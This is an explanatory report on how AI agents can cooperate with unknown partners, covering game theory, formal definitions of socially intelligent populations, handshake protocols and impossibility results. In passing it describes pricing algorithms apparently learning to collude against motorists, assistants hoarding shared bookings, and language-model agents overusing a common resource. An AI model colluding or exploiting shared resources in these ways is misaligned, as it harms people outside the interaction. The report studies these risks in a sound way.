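# Social intelligence and cooperation with unknown partners as an approach to safe multi-agent AI

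## Why AI systems need to cooperate with strangers

Social intelligence generally means the ability to understand, predict and work with others. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study it because AI systems increasingly buy, schedule, drive and negotiate for people, often interacting with parties they have never dealt with. One proposal for making these interactions safe is to build AI that can cooperate with any member of a population it has not seen before, much as people do with new colleagues. The proposal draws on machine learning and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

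*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the AI company Anthropic ran among its own staff, which suggests how AI agents might trade on people's behalf in the future. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for under ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week without asking their humans for approval. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12, yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair. The conditions were easier than those of an open market, because the people on both sides were colleagues and every agent was a version of Claude. An open market would mix agents from rival developers.

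An unknown partner is a human or AI that an agent did not train with and whose strategy and preferences it has not been told. The target population is the group these partners come from. Better documentation would not remove the agent's uncertainty about them. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* that agents from different companies will not have access to each other's source code, and that people may be unable to fully describe their own preferences and future behaviour.

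### Two games

Most of what follows relies on two small games. In each, two players choose at the same time, and a payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every pair of choices, with the row player's payoff first. A higher payoff is better for the player who receives it.

| Coordination game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | C (cooperate) | D (defect) |
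|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

In the coordination game, both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. Moving from (B, B) to (A, A) would be a Pareto improvement, but a player who switches alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. A and B are conventions, ways to coordinate that work only if the partner uses them too. Driving on the left and driving on the right are also conventions, though neither is better than the other.

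Skill at chess or two-player poker does not help here. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in games of pure conflict between two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff even if the opponent deviates, so a developer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will meet. The coordination game offers only a poor guarantee. An agent that plays A a third of the time and B otherwise can expect 2/3 against any partner, which is less than even the worse convention pays. To do better, it has to know something about its partner.

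The prisoner's dilemma has a different problem. Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates (C), and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects (D). Defecting is therefore always the better reply, and (D, D) is the only equilibrium, even though both players would earn more at (C, C). Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Social dilemmas are one kind of mixed-motive game, an interaction in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

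### Faithful delegates, worse results

AI delegates could also make the players' choices for them. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose two users have such assistants and face the payoffs in the second matrix, where C now means booking one table and D means booking them all. Each assistant correctly works out that hoarding serves its own user better whatever the other does, so both hoard, and each user gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both assistants booked one table. A developer who examined either assistant alone would find no fault in it. A less reliable assistant that sometimes failed to hoard would raise the users' combined payoff but lower its own user's.

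*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes this split. It distinguishes problems of control, where an agent fails to act on the preferences of its principal (the person it acts for), from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. It proves that even when control is perfect, with every agent sharing its principal's preferences exactly and always playing a best response, the only equilibrium can waste almost everything the principals could have had. For example, if we raise the payoff for mutual cooperation in the game above to 2.9 and cut the payoff for mutual defection to 0.1, defection is still the better reply to whatever the other agent does, but each user now gets 2.8 less than under mutual cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 3.

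Alignment, the work of giving a system the right objectives, remains just as necessary. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each and varied one factor at a time. The principals' average payoff rose with better control and with better cooperation, and in games that small, similarity of preferences affected the payoff more than skill did. Both control and cooperation are needed, and a developer who works on a single system can secure only control.

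Real delegates can talk, meet again or sign contracts, and Sourbut and colleagues similarly note that agents with better means of cooperating would not be facing a true prisoner's dilemma. But somebody has to build those means. Another solution would be to sell assistants that always put the common good first. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation observes in *Cooperative Agents*, a section of its online course, that most people and companies would probably prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them. In the matrix, a user with an unconditionally generous assistant gets 0 whenever the other user has picked a loyal one, so the choice of assistant is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

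### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI systems by how closely their objectives agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. To produce an example, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, a rule based on Indian practice. In 40 simulated scenes, the specialised pair failed 31 times, usually by leaving the vehicle no clear path. Unspecialised copies failed twice. The experiment shows that two drivers can each follow their own rule competently and still block an ambulance together. The 77.5% failure rate doesn't predict how often this would happen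 on real roads, because the experimenters deliberately gave the models conflicting rules.

They use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be improved for at least one player without making another worse off, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Their example is GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the resource collapses if they take too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models in that 2024 study sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. When one agent began to overuse it, others often responded by taking more. Those models are now several generations old, but newer models would face the same incentive.

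Collusion is cooperation where others need the agents to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and a study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations shared a market, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. The evidence is indirect, because it infers behaviour from margins, but such software can learn that high prices are profitable without any instruction to collude. The stations' situation fits the prisoner's dilemma well. Cooperating (C) means holding the price up, defecting (D) means undercutting, and (C, C) is a Pareto improvement over (D, D) for the two sellers. The matrix leaves out the motorists, who pay the higher price. An obvious objection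 to making AI systems better at cooperating is that a gain for every player can be a loss for people outside the game.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication is impractical. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from agents' incentives, because more capable agents may pursue those incentives more effectively.

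### From pick-up football to cooperative AI

Work on cooperation with strangers began with the easier case, in which everyone wants the same thing. In 2010, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, challenged the field to create an agent that could collaborate with "previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. One of its examples is a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. The passers-by who rush over do not share a language or know one another, or know who has a phone or first-aid training, yet they have to divide up the work at once. Another example is a pick-up football game, where a good player soon sees whether to take the centre of the field or a supporting role. In robot football at the time, by contrast, one group of programmers designed the whole team and settled its signals and positions beforehand.

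The challenge included a test for comparing two candidate teammates. It uses a pool of agents, each of which can do the task in some team. An evaluator draws a team that performs adequately, replaces a random member with one candidate, and records the score. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks and teams, then does the same with the other candidate. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. A candidate may know what sort of agents the pool contains, but not which of them it has joined. It also has to work with them as they are, because some will be old programs that nobody can change.

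Stone and colleagues assumed throughout that the teammates' goals align perfectly, as in the coordination game. The prisoner's dilemma became prominent in a later programme, which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues at Oxford and the AI company DeepMind set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They distinguished a "vertical" problem, getting a machine to do what its principal wants, from a "horizontal" one between several principals whose preferences all count. They thought researchers were focusing elsewhere. Roughly 10 to 15% of machine learning papers' citations to work on multi-agent situations went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics, although such games are rare among all possible games.

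Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that cooperation needs into four, and illustrate them with self-driving cars.

*Understanding* means predicting what others will do, using their beliefs and preferences if necessary. For example, predicting what a pedestrian looking at a phone will do may require working out whether they have noticed the car. Understanding is enough in the coordination game, because an agent that knows its partner's habit only has to match it.

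*Communication* helps when partners don't know each other's habits. A car waiting for a parking space could tell the drivers behind it why it has stopped. In the coordination game, a player who announces "A" is believable, because if the partner believes the announcement and plays A, the announcer does best by playing A too. But a promise to play C in the prisoner's dilemma isn't believable, because the player gains by breaking it whatever the listener does.

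*Commitment* fills that gap. One driver may be willing to let another cross the lane, but only if the other is bound to keep moving. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may be able to bind itself to cooperate if and only if its partner does. The partner then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it no longer has a reason to defect.

*Institutions* are the rules that players act under, from informal norms to courts and road pricing. They can change the game itself. For example, a fine of 2 for every defection would make C the better choice whichever move the other player makes.

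Researchers have warned that some of these abilities are close to coercion, and the field has responded. The 2026 seminars of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the area, include one on how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other and another on auditing groups of agents for collusion. The field still has no agreed account of what makes an agent cooperative. The foundation's course describes a formal definition as an open research problem and asks students to attempt one.

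### The proposal

This report examines an answer proposed in one line of work. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) raised the question of whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with any socially intelligent partner. A year later, Loftin and colleagues turned this question into a learning problem. Their AI watches members of the target population interact and must then do nearly as well with a member as the members do with each other.

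*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) explains why copying people may not be enough. In its invented example, a team lead named Alice spends weeks teaching an AI assistant to be considerate, but it still sends curt messages under pressure and assigns work unfairly to colleagues who have mentioned personal constraints. The colleagues stop mentioning their constraints. A human assistant might notice the silence and ask about it, but the AI learned from conversations between humans, who seldom had reason to go silent in this way, so it hasn't learned how to respond. The paper's proposed remedy assumes that people adapt to whoever they work with, and that any working population already has conventions for taking on newcomers, which an AI could learn by observation.

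As an approach to safety, this amounts to a chain of four claims, and a break in any of them weakens the whole.

1. AI systems will often meet unknown partners. Commerce between delegates points that way, though how strange the strangers will be is uncertain. Many agents derive from the same few underlying models, and developers could agree on shared protocols.
2. The skill that such meetings call for can be defined exactly, and an agent can learn it from a realistic amount of observation. Conventions can be as arbitrary as a secret handshake, so good general reasoning may not reveal them.
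3. The skill carries over to populations the agent has not met. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles and then struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves by such small means as inching forward at a junction.
4. Agents that have the skill cause less harm. For this they must also be inclined to use it, and their gains must not come at the expense of people outside the interaction, as they did at the petrol stations.

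## A formal definition of a socially intelligent population

Two surgeons who have never met can often operate together well because similar training has taught them the same conventions. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) formally defines this kind of competence as a property of a group. A set of agents is a socially intelligent population if each agent is consistent and any two of them are compatible. An agent is consistent if, whoever its partner is, it earns nearly as much as it would have by always playing the best single action in hindsight. Two agents are compatible if together they do nearly as well as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium.

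This definition is much narrower than the ordinary sense of social intelligence. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, which gave an earlier version of the definition, states in a footnote that it does not try to capture the nuances of the psychological concept.

### A repeated game with private types

In the model, two agents play the same matrix game for a fixed number of rounds, T, and each chooses one of N actions per round. Each agent has a type, θ, that determines its payoffs. A type might represent a surgeon's experience or an office worker's preference for blunt feedback. An agent knows its own type but not its partner's, and it sees its partner's actions but not its partner's payoffs. In the 2023 version, both players knew the types, so they didn't need to communicate their preferences. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 in the formal statements, but the examples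 below mostly use whole numbers.

One round can be a large piece of work, such as a complete operation in the hospital example, so T rounds make up a working relationship. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues define an agent as a rule for conducting that whole relationship, which they call a meta-strategy. The rule takes the agent's type and everything that has happened so far, and gives the probability of each action in the next round. It must cover every type the agent might have, so it describes how someone would behave both as a novice and as an expert.

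### Consistency

Consistency rests on a quantity called external regret. Write aₜ for the agent's action in round t, bₜ for the partner's, and G(a, b; θ) for what an agent of type θ earns by playing a against b. The agent's external regret after T rounds is

R = maxₐ Σₜ [ G(a, bₜ; θ) − G(aₜ, bₜ; θ) ]

The agent's regret is the most it could have earned by playing a single action in every round against the partner's recorded actions, minus what it actually earned. Suppose that in ten rounds of the coordination game from the previous section, where matching on A earns 2 and matching on B earns 1, the partner played A six times and B four times, while the agent always played B. The agent earned 4. Playing A throughout would have earned 12, so its regret is 8, or 0.8 per round.

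An agent is (δ, ε, T)-consistent if, for every type θ and every partner strategy,

R / T ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ

Here ε is the regret per round that we tolerate, and δ is the chance that regret exceeds this limit. We need δ because agents may randomise. Game theorists also call this property Hannan consistency or no regret.

Consistency is demanding because it must hold against every partner strategy, including those of partners who set out to make the agent look foolish. Powers and Shoham's earlier *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* required a nearly optimal payoff only against a chosen class of opponents, plus a safe minimum against everyone else. The 2023 version of the social intelligence model dropped the restriction to a chosen class so that an agent could not retreat to a safe, uncooperative strategy when it met another learner. Consistency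 also limits how members treat a newcomer. Çelikok and colleagues point out that without it, a member could punish a newcomer for the rest of the game after a single slip.

*Towards a Unifying Model* calls it unlikely that most real agents, including humans, run a no-regret algorithm. It suggests that they more plausibly keep a rough count of their partner's past actions and play the best reply to it, which is called fictitious play. The 2023 model therefore included a weaker kind of consistency, which only requires an agent to do about as well as fictitious play would have done. The 2025 definition uses only the stronger, no-regret kind.

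On the other side, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, cite experiments in which no-regret learning helped to explain human behaviour in games. They also measured the regret of language models and found that it usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds, though GPT-4, then an advanced model, failed in some simple cases. Tests like these can show that an agent isn't consistent, but not that it is, because they try only some of the possible partners.

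### Compatibility

Two consistent agents can still get stuck in a poor outcome. If both play B throughout the coordination game, each earns 1 per round and has no regret, since switching to A against a partner who plays B would have earned 0. Yet each could have earned 2 per round if both had played A. So the definition needs a second condition and a standard of success.

The standard is the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game such that no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The comparison is only with other equilibria. The 2024 preprint by Loftin and colleagues used a looser version, which ruled out an equilibrium only if another was strictly better for both players. Under that version, an equilibrium with payoffs (5, 5) would qualify even if another had payoffs (5, 9). The 2025 version excludes the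 (5, 5) equilibrium.

Two agents are (δ, ε, T)-compatible if, for every combination of types, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. There is a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, paying v₁ and v₂ per round, such that

vᵢ − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢₜ ≤ ε for both i = 1 and i = 2

where uᵢₜ is what player i actually earned in round t. In words, neither player's average falls more than ε short of what that equilibrium would have paid it.

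Bandyopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with an experienced surgeon, who chooses the row, and an inexperienced one, who chooses the column.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7, 7 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Balanced** | 4, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 |
| **Fast** | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 4, 2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other. If the inexperienced surgeon is cautious, the experienced one can earn 7 from Cautious, 4 from Balanced or 3 from Fast, so Cautious is best. Against Balanced, the same three choices earn 4, 6 and 5, and against Fast they earn 3, 5 and 4, so Balanced is best in both cases. The inexperienced surgeon's best replies follow the same pattern. The game therefore has two equilibria, (Balanced, Balanced), where each surgeon earns 6, and (Cautious, Cautious), where each earns 7.

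In a third equilibrium, both surgeons randomise between Balanced and Cautious, but their expected payoffs are only 5.2 and about 5.7. (Cautious, Cautious) gives both surgeons more than either of the other equilibria, so it is the only Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium.

Compatibility then requires each surgeon to average at least 7 − ε. A pair that settles on (Balanced, Balanced) is perfectly consistent, because neither surgeon could have done better by acting differently, given the other's past actions, but each averages one point less than 7. Payoffs lost while finding the right equilibrium also count. If the pair plays (Balanced, Cautious) for the first 5 of 100 operations and (Cautious, Cautious) from then on, the experienced surgeon averages 6.85 and the inexperienced one 6.9. They are compatible if ε is 0.15, but not if it is 0.1.

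The table doesn't quite match the paper's story, in which an experienced surgeon mistakes a novice for another expert, chooses Fast and does badly. In the table, Fast gives the experienced surgeon a lower payoff than Balanced whatever the colleague does. And since each surgeon's payoffs depend only on their own type and the two actions, (Cautious, Cautious) would also be the best outcome for two experts or two novices. The surgeon game is a good example of choosing the better of two equilibria, but it doesn't show why private types make that choice hard.

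Suppose we change the coordination game slightly so that some people prefer A and others prefer B. Everyone gets 0 from a mismatch, 2 from matching on their favourite and 1 from matching on the other action. Two players with the same favourite should both play it. For a mixed pair, (A, A) gives 2 to the player who prefers A and 1 to the other, while (B, B) does the reverse. Neither outcome is better for both players, so both are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. The right choice now depends on the partner's preference, and for a mixed pair it also depends on a convention.

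The mixed pair also shows that compatibility does not depend on fairness. A population in which the agent that prefers B always gives way is compatible, and so is one in which the two agents take turns.

### A handshake that meets the definition

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues construct a population that satisfies both conditions, using what they call a handshake protocol. Before play begins, the population has settled on a k-round signal for each type and one Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium for each pair of types. Each member then follows four steps.

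1. For the first k rounds, play the signal for your own type.
2. If the partner's moves match no type's signal, switch permanently to a fallback rule.
3. Otherwise, play your part of the equilibrium agreed for the two types, and keep track of your regret.
4. If your regret passes a set threshold, switch permanently to the fallback rule.

In the game of A-lovers and B-lovers, the signal could be a single round in which everyone plays their favourite, and the convention could be that mixed pairs play A from then on. Over 100 rounds, a mixed pair mismatches in the first and matches on A in the other 99. The pair easily passes both tests. The A-lover averages 1.98 and the B-lover 0.99, each within 0.02 of the equilibrium payoffs. The A-lover has no regret, and the B-lover's total regret is 1, because playing A in the first round would have earned one more point.

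In practice, a handshake can look much less like a code. For example, two surgeons might both begin cautiously. Over the next few operations, one moves to a balanced pace and then a fast one while the other stays cautious, and from this each learns how experienced the other is.

Step 3 is there because an outsider could imitate a signal and then do something else. Checking each move against the agreement wouldn't always expose the impostor, since the agreed equilibrium may involve randomising, and then no single move proves anything. Regret works better as an alarm. When both players keep to an equilibrium, neither expects to gain by deviating, so regret should stay small. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stays at or below √(2T ln(2/δ)) for both. (This regret uses the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, which removes the effect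 of its own luck.)

The alarm goes off when regret exceeds

k + ε(T − k) − √( ((T − k)/2) ln N ) − 1

The agent can lose at most k during the handshake, since no round is worth more than 1. The next term is the tolerance for the remaining rounds. From this the agent subtracts a reserve for the regret it may incur after switching to the fallback, and 1 more for the round in which it crosses the threshold. It therefore switches early enough to keep its total regret within bounds.

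The fallback rule is multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm. It starts with equal weights on all actions. After each round it multiplies the weight of each action a by exp(ηG(a, bₜ; θ)), where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning, and then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Actions that would have done well against the partner's actual moves become more likely. (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues print a minus sign in the exponent, which would be correct for losses but not for payoffs.) With a suitable η, the expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln N), whatever the partner does. For three actions and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 23 in total, or 0.023 per round on the scale from 0 to 1.

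An agent that falls back can end up accommodating a stubborn partner rather than punishing it. Suppose an outsider meets an A-lover, signals as a B-lover, and then plays B forever instead of the agreed A. The A-lover's regret rises by 1 every round until the alarm goes off. It then uses multiplicative weights, learns that B is the best reply to someone who always plays B, and ends up playing B too.

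Agents that follow these steps form a socially intelligent population, but the proof gives a small tolerance ε only when the relationship is long. The published formula for ε has a term that grows with the number of rounds, apparently because a division is missing. With the division restored, three actions and δ = 0.05 give an ε of about 0.68 for 50 rounds after the handshake, 0.15 for 1,000 and 0.05 for 10,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.68 is a very weak guarantee, and few pairs of surgeons will operate together 1,000 times. But these are worst-case bounds. When the agreed equilibrium involves no randomising, as with (Cautious, Cautious), members who keep to it have no regret after the handshake.

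### The prisoner's dilemma

The handshake works because neither player regrets the agreed outcome. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma lacks this property because each player gets 2 but could get 3 by defecting alone.

No other equilibrium beats mutual defection, which gives each agent a payoff of 1, so it counts as Pareto-optimal. Two agents who always defect earn exactly this payoff, so they are compatible. They are also consistent, because no other action would have earned them more against any record of play. A population of agents who always defect therefore fully meets the definition.

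Now take two players who use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. They cooperate in every round and earn twice as much as the defectors. This passes the compatibility test, which only requires a minimum payoff. But each player's partner always cooperated, and defecting every time against those same moves would have earned 3 per round instead of 2. Each player therefore has an external regret of 1 per round, however long the game lasts, and fails consistency.

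Whatever the partner does in a given round, a player earns exactly 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. External regret in this game is therefore the number of rounds in which the player cooperated. If we tolerate a regret of 0.05 per round, a consistent player can cooperate in at most 5% of rounds, no matter what strategy it uses.

The fallback rule behaves this way in simulation. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) simulated pairs of multiplicative-weights players in a prisoner's dilemma where each player received 0.9 for mutual cooperation and 0.1 for mutual defection. Both players settled on defection within the first 100 rounds and averaged 0.11 each over 1,000 rounds.

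External regret holds the partner's record fixed, but a tit-for-tat partner would stop cooperating with a defector. Cooperating with such a partner for 100 rounds earns 200. External regret compares this with the 300 that defection would have earned if the partner had never reacted. In reality, constant defection earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 102. Powers and Shoham wrote in 2004 that even against tit-for-tat, the only universally consistent strategy is to defect every time.

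Other measures of regret do account for the partner's reactions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, compare what a player earned with what it could have earned by following another strategy from the start, given how the partner would have responded. Against tit-for-tat, the best alternative is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 201. By this measure, the constant cooperator's total regret is 1 and the constant defector's is 99.

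Consistency could be redefined using such a measure, but it would then be harder to guarantee. Multiplicative weights keeps external regret low against any partner, whereas Liu and colleagues prove that no similar guarantee is possible for their measure unless, among other conditions, the partner has imperfect recall of the past. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and Marinov, 2018) shows that in some settings any play that does well on external regret must do badly on a measure that counts reactions, and vice versa. This conflict disappears if the partner also uses a suitable learning algorithm.

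The definition still allows some gains from repetition. Powers and Shoham use the game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or yields. If one dares and the other yields, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets nothing. Players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. Against a partner who alternates, always daring would have averaged 2 and always yielding 1.5, so neither player has regret. Turn-taking is therefore fully consistent. It is also compatible, because one of the game's Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, in which both players randomise, pays only 4/3 each.

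Consistency therefore rules out any arrangement in which a player keeps passing up a better reply to what the other is doing. The definition covers coordination between parties who don't know each other's preferences, but not cooperation that depends on resisting a temptation to defect. Two restaurant-booking assistants that hoard tables would count as socially intelligent, while two that held back for each other's sake would not. For the same reason, two petrol stations facing exactly these payoffs could not keep their prices high and remain consistent, so the definition also excludes some cooperation that outsiders would not want.

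### Why use this standard?

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measure success against equilibria because of games like the prisoner's dilemma, where consistency can rule out the outcomes that would be best for both players. In some games, nothing could satisfy a definition that required both consistency and those outcomes. *Towards a Unifying Model* describes the aim as finding "a notion of cooperation that does not preclude consistency". Equilibria meet this requirement because two players who keep to one expect no regret.

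The fixed number of rounds also works against cooperation. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, neither player has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. As Liu and colleagues note, when a one-round game has a single equilibrium, repeating it a known number of times adds no new equilibrium, provided that players must act rationally at every point in the game. Cooperation needs either an open-ended number of rounds or players who depart from this strict reasoning, and the model has neither.

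The choice is easier to accept in the setting Bandyopadhyay and colleagues imagine, where a hospital brings in an AI assistant as second surgeon. They mention customer support, legal work, software development and factory robots as similar cases. The assistant has no interests of its own, and it joins people who already work together and mostly want the same thing but differ in pace, skill or style. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a cautious employee paired with one who needs directness. The two have to recognise the difference and adjust how they talk, and neither has much to gain by cheating.

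Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that compatibility is a reasonable assumption in such places, because professions develop shared norms over a long time and people who can't work with their colleagues don't remain members. This is plausible for the average pair, but the definition covers every pair. The allowance δ allows for bad luck within a pairing, not for a small share of pairings that never work, so a hospital with two surgeons who could never work together would not meet the definition.

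Social intelligence in this sense is also relative to a group. Two hospitals could each meet the definition while using different signals or conventions for mixed pairs. A surgeon who moved between them would give the wrong signal, and the new colleagues would fall back on multiplicative weights. The two staffs combined might therefore not be a socially intelligent population, even though each is one separately. An AI assistant that fits in at the first hospital may likewise fail at the second, unless it has some way to learn the local conventions, such as watching the staff work together.

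## What can be guaranteed with an unknown partner

No learning algorithm is guaranteed to cooperate with every partner that adapts to it. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves this for repeated games, even when the partner always forgives earlier mistakes. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about the partner. Assuming that the partner comes from a socially intelligent population helps, but an agent still has to observe that population before it can cooperate with its members.

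### Partners that adapt

Loftin and Oliehoek begin with a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice, the learner, picks a row, and Bob, her unknown partner, picks a column. The numbers are Alice's payoffs.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bob follows one of two strategies, known as grim triggers. He either plays b₁ until Alice plays a₂, or plays b₂ until she plays a₁. In both cases, he then switches to b₃ forever. If Alice knew which strategy she faced, she could earn 2 in every round. But she has to make her first move without knowing, and a wrong move leaves her with 1 per round for good. The best she can do is toss a coin to choose between a₁ and a₂ and stick with the result, which earns her 3/2 per round on average.

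The missing 1/2 is Alice's adaptive regret. Write V(π, φ) for her long-run average payoff when she follows strategy π and Bob follows φ, and let E be a set of simple alternatives, such as always playing a₁. Then

adaptive regret = max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

Unlike external regret, this measure accounts for how Bob would have reacted to e. The two measures can differ a lot. Once Bob has switched to b₃, both rows give Alice a payoff of 1, so her external regret is close to zero even though a different first move could have earned her twice as much.

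Colleagues seldom punish a single slip forever, so Loftin and Oliehoek rule out grim triggers. They assume that Bob's strategy is open-ended, which means that for each alternative e there is a number μₑ such that

V(e, φ | h) = μₑ for every history h

If Alice switches to e permanently, her long-run average will be μₑ whatever has happened before. She can repair any mistake, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

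Earlier algorithms guaranteed no adaptive regret by assuming that Alice can judge a strategy within some fixed or slowly growing number of rounds. Even ordinary learners break this assumption. Suppose Bob wants the same outcomes as Alice and uses fictitious play, meaning he plays the best reply to her past moves. If she has played a₁ 100 times, she must play a₂ more than 100 times before he reliably answers with b₂, and after a million rounds of a₁ she would need more than a million of a₂.

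The theorem says that for any N ≥ 3 there is a game with N actions per player in which, whatever algorithm Alice uses, some open-ended strategy for Bob leaves her with an adaptive regret of at least

½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and δ is an arbitrarily small positive number. With δ close to 0, the bound is about 0.056 for N = 3, 0.32 for N = 10 and 0.48 for N = 100, and it approaches ½ as N grows. The proof reaches this bound by simplifying a slightly stronger one in its last step. The stronger bound gives 0.083, 0.36 and 0.49 for the same values of N.

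The proof uses a game in which both players choose a number from 1 to N, and Alice earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. Bob begins by choosing at random, so Alice learns nothing from his moves.

Suppose Alice eventually commits to one number. Bob can use her algorithm to work out roughly when she will have committed and which number she is least likely to choose. He chooses at random until then. Afterwards, he matches her if she plays that unlikely number and otherwise keeps choosing at random. She very likely settles on a different number, so she matches him only by luck, 1 time in N. If she had played the unlikely number, she would have earned 1 per round. With ten numbers, her regret is at least about 0.8.

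Suppose instead that she never stops exploring. Bob can predict how long she will stay with each number and choose at random until she has probably moved on. He would match any number she stayed with long enough, but she nearly always leaves too soon to discover this. Bob can also make the required wait longer each time. Her regret in the ten-number game is then at least about 0.9.

It helps if Alice decides at random whether to commit or keep exploring. In the ten-number game, the bound is lowest if she explores forever with probability 4/9. But Bob can still choose the response that hurts her more, so she loses at least 0.36 per round.

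Each of these Bobs is built to defeat one particular algorithm, and Alice is unlikely to meet one by chance. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but an algorithm could still do well with most partners. When Alice switches between committing and exploring, there may be no computer program that can carry out Bob's strategy, because a program trying to predict her next switch could run forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could succeed with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

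They suggest requiring that Bob's adaptation make sense given what he believes about Alice. For instance, he could be required to use a complicated strategy only if he expects it to outperform every simpler one. A Bob who is sure that Alice will play a₁ would have no reason to use a grim trigger, since always playing b₁ is simpler and gives the same payoff.

### Secret codes

Consistency also limits how perversely a partner can behave. The Bob who went on choosing at random after Alice had settled on a number isn't consistent if he shares her payoffs. In the ten-number game, he earns 0.1 per round on average when he could earn 1 by matching her, so his external regret is 0.9 per round.

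When both players receive the same payoff, an AI needs only a consistent partner to reach the best joint outcome. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Bandyopadhyay (2025) points out that the AI can work out that outcome and keep playing its half. The partner's regret would grow every round until it played the other half.

This doesn't work if the AI doesn't know what its partner wants. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give an example in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. One type of partner gets 4 when the AI plays B and 2 when it plays A, and another type gets the reverse. The partner has no regret whatever it plays, so its moves need not reveal its type. The AI can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, the partner gets 2 instead of 4 in every round.

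Members of a socially intelligent population can solve this problem by signalling their types to each other, but an outsider may not know the signals. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* shows that, given any socially intelligent population, we can construct another whose members open with a "secret code" and switch to some consistent but unhelpful strategy if the other player gets it wrong. With two actions, there are more than a million possible 20-round codes, and a newcomer gets one attempt. Learning to cooperate with every socially intelligent partner is therefore as hard as learning to cooperate with every consistent one.

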